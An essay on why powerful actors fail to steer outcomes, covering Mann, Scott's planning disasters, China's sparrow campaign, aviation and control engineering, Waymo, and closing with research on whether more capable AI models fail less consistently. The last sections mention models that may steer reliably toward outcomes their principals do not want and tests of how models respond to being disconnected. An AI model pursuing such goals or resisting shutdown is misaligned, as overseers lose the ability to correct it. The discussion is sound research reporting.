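A state may be free to give any order and still be unable to get people to follow it. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes *despotic power*, the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, from *infrastructural power*, the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. His example of a despot is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have it done if the victim is nearby, but has much more trouble with people who are out of sight. The leaders of a modern democracy can't execute their critics, but their tax office can deduct tax from almost everyone's wages before workers receive them.

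| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Infrastructural power has grown over the centuries with literacy, standard weights and measures, and faster communications, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a long-term trend. Mann suspects that despotic power can weaken infrastructural power, because Britain mobilized its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. This comparison of three countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government that has to negotiate may get more cooperation.

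Infrastructural power extends a state's reach and improves its steering in a narrow sense, because more people do what the state tells them. But it doesn't make the state's instructions wiser. A mistaken farming rule does far more harm when every village obeys it than when nobody outside the capital does.

### Scott's explanation of planning disasters

Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, tries to explain why ambitious states have done so much harm while trying to improve people's lives. He begins with the fact that officials need to understand a place to govern it. A village may have its own measures of land and complicated customs about who can graze animals where, and a tax collector from the capital can't follow any of it. So the state simplifies by imposing standard measures and drawing a map that assigns each plot to one taxable owner. Because courts enforce the map, it changes the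 village as well as describing it, and people whose customary rights don't appear on it can lose them.

Scott's model for this process is scientific forestry, which began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Foresters wanted to predict how much timber they could sell, so they counted usable wood and ignored everything else. Then they made the forest resemble their accounts by clearing mixed woodland and planting rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop did well, partly because it fed on the rich soil left by the old forest. Later crops did worse. The foresters had removed or disturbed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that helped keep the soil fertile and the trees healthy. Spruce take decades to mature, so the damage took about a century to become clear.

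Scott stresses that people's welfare and freedom depend on simplification. A government can't pay pensions without a list of pensioners, for example. He argues that simplification leads to full disaster only when three other conditions are present: a "high-modernist" faith that science can redesign nature and society, an authoritarian state willing to use its power to do so, and a civil society too weak to resist. A weak civil society makes steering harder because the people who could object to a plan are often the ones who can see it failing. Farmers know things about their own fields that no survey records, and Scott thinks planners should take this practical knowledge as seriously as formal science.

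The economist Brad DeLong admired the book but thought its argument was old. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) describes it as the last stage in the Austrian school of economics' long fight against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, a member of that school, had argued in the 1940s that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that market prices let people use it without anyone gathering it. But Scott doesn't think markets solve the problem. He says large companies simplify in the same way as state bureaucracies, and a timber company could have planted the same rows of spruce.

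### China's campaign against sparrows

China's campaign to exterminate sparrows met all four of Scott's conditions, and economists have estimated the damage. In the mid-1950s, farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he added the birds to a list of pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. But sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. In spring and summer, insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a young sparrow's diet.

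The state had the power to act on a huge scale. In 1958 officials mobilized millions of people to smash eggs, tear down nests, shoot birds with slingshots, and bang pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until they died of exhaustion. According to official records, people killed roughly two billion sparrows within two years, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers distrust this figure because local officials had reasons to exaggerate. Whatever the true number, sparrows almost disappeared from China.

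Estimating the effect on harvests is difficult, because nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign and officials had inflated the harvest figures. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses modern bird sightings and environmental data to estimate how suitable each county was for sparrows. Its harvest figures come from county histories that local experts compiled decades later, when there was less reason to lie. The paper compares harvests before and after 1958 in counties with more and less suitable habitat, since the campaign should have done more damage where there had been more sparrows to kill.

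Crop output had followed similar paths in the two groups of counties before 1958, except that wheat output grew slightly faster where sparrows were common. From 1958 to 1961, each additional standard deviation (a measure of typical variation among counties) in suitability for sparrows went with a further fall of 5.3 per cent in rice output and 8.7 per cent in wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the sparrow-friendly counties. This helps to rule out bad weather, which would probably have hurt all three crops. Frank and colleagues also checked whether those counties had simply pursued Mao's other policies more eagerly, and the results held.

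The government then made the shortage worse. It took a share of each county's grain for redistribution. Because it expected harvests to grow once the sparrows were gone, it demanded more from the counties where harvests had fallen most, and it didn't correct this until 1961. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, each additional standard deviation of suitability for sparrows was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6 per cent of that year's average death rate. Frank and colleagues think the loss of the sparrows would probably have killed fewer people without these grain demands.

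For the country as a whole, they estimate that killing the sparrows reduced rice and wheat output by 27 million tons, about a fifth of the output lost during the famine, and caused 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5 per cent of the famine's deaths. These national figures are less certain than the comparison between counties, which shows only how much worse one county did than another. Turning those differences into national totals requires assuming that damage rose in proportion to how suitable a county's habitat was for sparrows. The death estimate also depends heavily on the results for 1960. Averaged over 1958 to 1961, the effect of suitability on death rates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although death rates were clearly higher in the half of counties with the most suitable habitat.

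The campaign was very effective at killing sparrows, but it did worse than nothing at producing more grain, which is the negative case of Barry's measure of decisiveness. The biologist Zhu Xi had warned that Frederick the Great tried to exterminate sparrows in Prussia in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import birds to replace them. Mao went ahead anyway. He agreed to replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list only after insects had spread across the country in 1959 and scientists had protested again. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

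The state could send an order to every village, but it couldn't get honest harvest reports back. Officials risked their careers if they admitted to a poor harvest, so they reported good ones, and the government kept exporting food while people starved. A trial of killing sparrows in a few counties might have revealed the damage within a season or two, although sparrows flying in from neighbouring counties could have hidden some of it.

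### Smallpox and natural disasters

Governments have also deliberately eradicated a species, the virus that causes smallpox, with great benefit. In 1967, when smallpox was killing perhaps two million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, began an intensified campaign against it. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

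This campaign shared some features with Scott's disasters. Its leaders had great faith in science and wanted to apply one plan to the whole world, and vaccinators in parts of South Asia sometimes used force. But the leaders changed the plan as they learned more. They had intended to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In late 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria, led by the American doctor William Foege, didn't have enough vaccine for that, so it concentrated on people near known cases and stopped the outbreak. Teams elsewhere adopted the method, searching for new cases and vaccinating the people around them.

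Feedback was also much better than in the sparrow campaign. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, so a team soon found out if it had missed someone. The teams counted cases of the disease itself, whereas Chinese officials counted dead birds, which gave them no information about grain. The side effects were smaller too, because no crop or animal depended on the smallpox virus. But once countries stopped vaccinating, younger people grew up without the vaccine's protection against mpox, a related disease.

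Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication because it had no animal host and the vaccine gave lasting protection. The WHO had much less success with malaria. Its eradication campaign, which ran from 1955 to 1969, eliminated the disease from a number of countries but failed across much of the tropics, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides. Since the WHO ran both campaigns, its general competence can't explain the whole difference in the results. Baldwin would have expected this difference, because the tools that worked so well against smallpox were poorly suited to malaria.

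In a 2005 study, the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. A country that can afford sound buildings, hospitals and warning systems can protect its people from an earthquake or a flood, so in this case more capability seems to bring more control.

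Kahn's results can't show exactly how much each factor contributes, since wealth, democracy and good institutions tend to go together. They also concern dangers that mostly come from outside the state. A rich country can protect its own citizens from floods very well while its emissions make floods more likely in other countries, and its record on disaster deaths would still look excellent.

### Famous disasters as evidence

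The sparrow and smallpox campaigns suggest that a powerful state is more likely to get what it intends when it measures what it cares about, hears bad news quickly and is willing to change course. But both cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often such states fail. The economist Paul Seabright made a similar complaint in the London Review of Books, writing that Scott was telling stories and seemed unaware of the bias this creates. He wondered what Scott was like when he travelled by air, presumably because the most memorable stories about flying would make anyone who relied on them terrified of it.

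Suppose that 20 government programmes end in disaster and that all 20 meet Scott's four conditions. If no other programmes met the conditions, the risk of disaster for a programme that meets them is 100 per cent, but if 200 programmes in total met them, the risk is 10 per cent. A historian who studies only the disasters can't tell which is true, because the same 20 programmes fail in both cases. Few books are written about the other 180 programmes, which may have been wasteful or even quite successful.

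Kahn avoided much of this problem by including countries where few people died, and Frank and colleagues avoided it by comparing counties that suffered to different degrees. Arreguín-Toft included both wars that strong states won and wars they lost. But a list of wars leaves out every dispute in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. Strong states get what they want with the least effort in those disputes, so omitting them probably makes strong states look worse at steering than they are.

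## The track record of engineered machines

Engineering records are often more complete than histories of wars and government programmes. Airlines log uneventful flights as well as crashes, so an analyst can calculate how often flights go wrong instead of relying on famous disasters. Most machines also do the same job many times, which makes an unintended result easier to recognize.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

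The usual story of the first aeroplane is that Samuel Langley concentrated on power and Wilbur and Orville Wright on control. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, used a $50,000 government grant to build the Great Aerodrome, a full-sized aircraft with an engine of about 52 horsepower. His crew launched it twice by catapult over the Potomac River in late 1903, and both times it fell into the water. Nine days after the second attempt, the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk with an engine of about 12 horsepower. They had spent years learning to balance and turn gliders, making hundreds of flights.

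The part about the Wrights holds up well, although it is partly true by definition. In Air & Space Magazine's *Who Flew First?*, a Smithsonian curator rejects earlier claimants because their machines could not stay in the air or fly under the pilot's control. A test that includes control will favour inventors who worked on control. The Wrights' later progress also supports the story. Their longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 they could circle a field for 24 miles. They had a better engine by then, but they had also redesigned the controls and practised a great deal.

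The part about Langley is weaker, because his Aerodrome crashed before anyone could steer it and so is poor evidence about what happens to a powerful aircraft without good controls. According to Flying's *Miracle on the Potomac*, he achieved stable, engine-powered flight with an unmanned model in 1896, so he had not ignored the problem of keeping an aircraft steady. Pilotfriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome* points out that his pilot never practised on gliders, but it also blames a weak structure and the catapult launch. Glenn Curtiss flew the Aerodrome in 1914, but only after modifying it significantly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* quotes Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator, who says that Langley's rivals, the Wrights, were encouraged that someone of his reputation believed human flight was possible.

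### How more force can mean less control

Extra force can make a machine harder to control when information about its effects arrives late. Suppose *x*(*t*) is the error at step *t*, such as the number of degrees by which a shower is too hot, and a controller removes a fraction *k* of the error at every step:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error shrinks toward zero as long as that factor is between −1 and 1, so *k* can be anything between 0 and 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots at every step but still settles.

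Now suppose the controller sees the error one step late:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−1)

Whether this settles depends on the numbers λ by which the error could be multiplied at every step, which are the solutions of λ² − λ + *k* = 0. If *k* is positive and no more than ¼, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades smoothly. If *k* is larger, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √*k* per step. The swings shrink only if *k* is less than 1, so one step of delay halves the range of corrections that work.

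In this table, the error has stood at 10 for at least one step before the controller starts.

| Step | *k* = 0.5, one step late | *k* = 1.2, one step late | *k* = 1.2, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −14 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −11.6 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 19.1 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.9 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.6 | −10.1 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −25.5 | 0.00 |

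With *k* = 1.2 and no delay, the error almost vanishes within four steps. If one step of delay is added, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed, and after eight steps the shower is further from the right temperature than at the start. Unlike the controllers to which Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies, this one gets complete information about the error, but gets it too late.

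A strong actor can avoid the problem by making smaller corrections. But *k* depends on both how far the controller turns the tap and how much hot water the tap delivers. If a plumber fits a boiler that doubles the effect of each turn, someone who keeps turning the tap as before goes from *k* = 0.6 to *k* = 1.2. Acting more often can have a similar effect, because the same delay in getting news then covers more steps. The upper limit on *k* falls as the delay grows, from about 0.62 for two steps to about 0.15 for ten.

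### Systems that are unstable by nature

A stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, whereas a shower at the wrong temperature stays there if nobody touches the tap. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) explains the trade-offs in controlling unstable systems like the stick. The article is based on a 1989 lecture by Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell.

Engineers define a controller's sensitivity, *S*, as the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller running divided by its size without it. Below 1 the controller helps, and above 1 it makes the disturbance worse. The value depends on the frequency of the disturbance, ω, which is low for a slow drift and high for a rattle. For a stable system, the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that

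∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. For an unstable system the total is π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable motions grow. Any controller that suppresses some disturbances therefore amplifies others, and if the system is unstable, it amplifies more than it suppresses. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of any.

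In theory, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over very high frequencies that nobody would notice. Real equipment responds accurately only up to some frequency Ω, so the amplification has to fit below it. If the system has one unstable motion that grows at rate *p*, spreading the amplification evenly gives

*S* = e^(π*p*/Ω)

For an upright stick of length *L*, with most of its weight at the top, *p* is √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein estimates that a person can respond to movements of up to about two cycles per second. The formula then gives an amplification of 1.9 for a five-foot stick, 4.1 for a one-foot stick and 7.4 for a six-inch one, which is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

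Below the speed of sound, the X-29, an experimental American jet, was about as hard to balance as the one-foot stick. Its designers had accepted some instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down and wastes lift. Stein calculated that, given the aircraft's computers and flexible frame, no controller that performed well enough could keep the amplification below about 1.75. That was too high for the usual military safety margins, so the X-29 flew under a special exemption. It completed 374 test flights without incident. Engineers can therefore control a highly unstable machine, but only if their equipment is fast enough. Stein suggests that Ω should be at least ten times *p*, though the X-29's was less than seven times *p*.

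A machine like this also depends completely on its controller. Stein says even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several copies and use the output that most of them agree on. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in a million. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a design error that all three share, the chance that this error makes them all fail in a given hour is 10 in a million. The X-29 therefore carried three backup channels with simpler controls and different electronics.

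Stein lastly warns that a controller with limited force can stabilize an unstable system only when the error is small. Suppose an error grows by half at every step and the controller can remove at most 10 units per step. An error of 18 shrinks to 17, 15.5, 13.25 and eventually zero, while an error of 22 grows to 23, 24.5, 26.75 and keeps growing. More force helps, because a controller that could remove 20 units per step could correct any error below 40. The Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 after its control surfaces could not move fast enough to stop an oscillation. Engineers redesigned the control software after each crash, and the second redesign worked.

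Stein sees the same problem in the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. The reactor was unstable at low power because steam strengthened the nuclear reaction and the stronger reaction made more steam. During a test, operators withdrew all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30, and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the reaction accelerated, the rods went in too slowly to stop it, and power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein stresses that no part broke. Later investigators put more blame on the design of the rods, which were the operators' main means of stopping the reactor but had graphite tips that briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core.

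### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He identified two features that make such accidents likely. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to another, with little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom ruins another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

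Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow doubted that better management could prevent all such accidents. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tightly coupled systems need central control and immediate obedience, and an organization can't easily have both. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

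Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organizations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. In their account, these high-reliability organizations put safety ahead of output, train constantly, study small errors and have people check one another's work. They also change their structure as needed. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor can stop flight operations after spotting a danger. This is a good answer to Perrow's claim that an organization can't combine obedience with local judgment. But the researchers chose only organizations with good records, which creates the same kind of bias as Scott's selection of disasters.

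The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in the archives, although this had looked like an easy case for the Berkeley group. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. In one close call during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

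Some safety measures created new dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. The Air Force had been flying bombers there partly to check on the station in case its communications failed. If a bomb had detonated, it could have destroyed the station and looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame individuals, which made it harder for the organization to learn.

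He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and that seems right about the number of close calls. But both theories can explain why none became a catastrophe. The Berkeley group could point out that someone or something stopped each one, while Perrow could call this luck. The absence of an accidental detonation does little to settle the matter, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 48 years from 1945 to 1993 without one would have been about 62 per cent. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because an inevitable accident could take any length of time to happen.

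### Why flying became safer

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airlines have become much safer while carrying more people at higher speeds. A typical airliner of the late 1930s carried about 21 passengers at some 200 miles an hour, and a large modern jet carries 300 or more at over 500. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, reports that commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 in 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, has published the latest worldwide figures, which include turboprops.

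| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average, 2021–2025 | Average, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions) | 36.1 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Deaths on board | 72 | 244 | 394 | 198 | 208 |

Eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights is about 0.2 per million. The rate has fallen more than a hundredfold since 1959, though the comparison is rough because the 1959 figures cover only jets. Progress has been much slower lately, and the overall accident rate in 2025 was almost exactly the ten-year average. The number of deaths varies far more from year to year because one crash of a large aircraft can kill hundreds of people. Two crashes, of an Air India and a PSA Airlines flight, accounted for over 77 per cent of the deaths in 2025, according to IATA.

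The number of accidents has fallen as well as the rate. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that accidents have continued to decrease each decade despite the growth in traffic, so in recent decades safety has improved faster than traffic has grown. At the start of the jet age, however, the number of fatal accidents almost certainly rose. The fatal accident rate fell about sevenfold between 1959 and 1969, but jets had only just entered service in 1959 and their traffic grew by much more than that.

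Airbus attributes safer flying to the technology that came with each generation of aircraft, together with continuous small improvements. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines. From the 1970s, airlines fitted devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. But technology can't be the whole explanation, because airlines with access to similar aircraft have very different safety records. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Airlines registered in Africa had 7.86, although this figure is based on only seven accidents.

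Investigation is another reason. After two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the fuselage split. The cause was metal fatigue, and designers of later airliners learned from the finding. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially, which gives investigators information about accidents that nearly happened. Improvements still depend on prompt investigation reports, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that late investigations are holding them back.

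Airlines have strong incentives to act on what investigators find, since pilots share the passengers' risk and customers can stay away after a crash. Manufacturers have also declined to use some available power. Stein reported in 1989 that neither Boeing nor McDonnell Douglas expected to build unstable airliners in the near future, although instability would have made them more efficient. Apart from a few supersonic models, airliners have not become much faster since the 1960s.

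### Waymo's driverless cars

Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its own analysis, Waymo found that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95 per cent lower. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48 per cent, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

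The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the figure would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74 per cent. An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), similarly found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths.

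A lower crash rate doesn't guarantee fewer crashes, because total driving may increase. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, but the threshold depends on which trips it replaces. If its cars replace human-driven ones, its own figures imply that they would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. If they replace train journeys or encourage trips people wouldn't otherwise make, every mile they drive adds some risk.

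Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its cars have had trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

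None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes even if that count included freeways. But they could have killed road workers. If each incursion had a one in ten chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance that all eleven caused no injuries.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026 for much the same problem, so Waymo, too, had been warned. A software update can correct thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but only if the update works. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened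 after the company installed what it believed was a fix.

### What let control keep pace

Repeated trials let engineers find rare faults. At current traffic levels, a fault that strikes once in a million flights will turn up about 39 times a year. By contrast, the people who ran America's nuclear weapons had few crises to learn from and could not rehearse a real one. A run of *n* trials without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. So after 48 years without an accidental detonation, the annual risk of one could still have been as high as 6 per cent.

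People can learn from a machine's failure if the wider system survives, even if those on board do not. The Wrights flew their gliders low over soft sand, so a bad landing usually left them with only some repairs to make. Airlines learned partly from crashes that killed everyone on board, because the industry survived and could apply the lessons to other aircraft. Looking only at technologies that survived makes the overall record seem better than it is, because it leaves out those that people tried and abandoned. Passenger airships, for example, largely disappeared after a series of disasters in the 1930s.

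Someone also has to find out why a failure happened and change the design. Gripen engineers had to do this twice, and Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses shows that experience and a quick update are not always enough. It is especially easy not to learn from harmless failures, since no victim's family demands an explanation. The officers Sagan describes had reasons to keep quiet about theirs, whereas aviation's confidential reporting system rewards pilots for speaking up.

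Machines are easier to steer toward intended goals when their tasks have limits. An airliner flies between prepared runways, under rules that forbid takeoff in some conditions. Waymo could withdraw its cars from freeways within days and keep them running on city streets, where it had far more evidence that they were safe. An AI agent working on open-ended tasks may have no such limits, so its operators can't always tell when it has moved beyond the conditions they tested.

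## Whether more capable AI models fail less consistently

Faults are easiest to fix when engineers can reproduce them. An AI model may act differently when given the same task twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. A single test reveals a mistake that the model makes on every attempt, but ten tests have an 82 per cent chance of missing a mistake that it makes in one attempt out of fifty. How consistently a model fails is also evidence of how well it steers. A model whose failures vary at random is hardly steering at all, but one that always fails in the same direction may be steering well toward an outcome its principals don't want.

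Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory holds that smarter agents are less coherent. If it is right, a very capable AI should mostly fail inconsistently. He reasoned that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and that requiring everything a system does to serve one well-defined goal is a severe constraint that gets harder to satisfy as the system can do more. He had also noticed that when language models misbehaved, they almost never had some other clear goal. They usually did something badly thought out, and rewording the request slightly could make them do something else.

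### The 2023 survey

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people to judge them. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them chose the 60 entities to be judged. One listed machine-learning models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people, and one institutions such as companies and governments. The people listed were all of average intelligence or above, because the person who chose them was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid.

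Five raters then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the intelligence group "How intelligent is this entity?" and told them to judge capability and ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. He worded the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it clearer. Raters considered how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" (a score that ranks outcomes), how well the behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

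He took some care to avoid influencing the answers. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, he shuffled the list for each of them, and he asked each rater about only one of the two qualities.

Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters also judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. But comparisons between categories are not very reliable. At least one rater put every organization above every individual person for intelligence, because organizations consist of people and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

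The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The trend was larger than the standard errors, but an average of six rankings is hard to interpret if the raters understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested it could mislead because people may see behaviour as incoherent when they don't understand it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain less of what it does.

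### What the raters may have been judging

One reader of the essay argued that the result for organizations could come from how they got onto the list. People can only list organizations they have heard of, and both intelligence and coherence help an organization become well known. Suppose there are 400 organizations, 100 for each combination of high or low intelligence and high or low coherence, and only the 300 that are high in at least one become well known. Every unintelligent organization among those 300 is coherent, but only half the intelligent ones are. A survey of well-known organizations would then find that smarter ones are less coherent, although the two qualities are unrelated among all 400.

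This can't easily explain the results for plants and animals, since an oak doesn't need to be coherent for people to have heard of it. A better explanation is that raters mistook simple behaviour for coherent behaviour. A thermostat, which Sohl-Dickstein's readers took as his model of coherence without intelligence, seems to pursue a goal only in its usual setting. If someone leaves a window open, it will run the heating all night because it can't close the window. The reader who raised the point about well-known organizations also imagined an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The oak won't pull the lever however dry it gets, while a rat might well learn to. The oak's behaviour is easier to describe than the rat's, but the oak is much worse at pursuing a goal when circumstances change, which is the ability that worries people about AI.

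Lauro Langosco's proposal to measure influence on the environment avoids this problem. People may be inconsistent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never exist unless someone was trying to make them. Influence is also the better measure for anyone who might be harmed, like the amoebas in gwern's argument. But if influence includes every change an agent causes, it measures only reach and doesn't distinguish the chemical plant's operator from the visitor with the hammer.

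### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein had restated his theory in statistical terms, which made it possible to test on AI models without asking for anyone's opinion. He, Alexander Hägele and three colleagues did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave each model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

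Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how widely its separate answers scatter around that average. They then defined

error-incoherence = Σ variance ÷ Σ error

where the sums run over all the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that all of its error comes from inconsistency.

A unit test, for example, is a small automatic check of a program that scores 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model's code passes a test in 70 per cent of attempts, its average score is 0.7. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the error is 0.30 and the error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 70 per cent.

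Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes less erratic, as these two hypothetical models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 80% |

Model B has the higher error-incoherence, but its variance is a fifth of Model A's and its total error is an eighth, so almost anyone would rather rely on Model B. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Someone who reads it as a measure of how unpredictable a model is will wrongly conclude that Model B is less predictable than Model A.

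### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. They added Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 to study the effect of model size. The tasks included difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge ones from MMLU. The models also had to repair real software in SWE-bench and answer safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question because their estimates of overall bias and variance stabilized at about that number.

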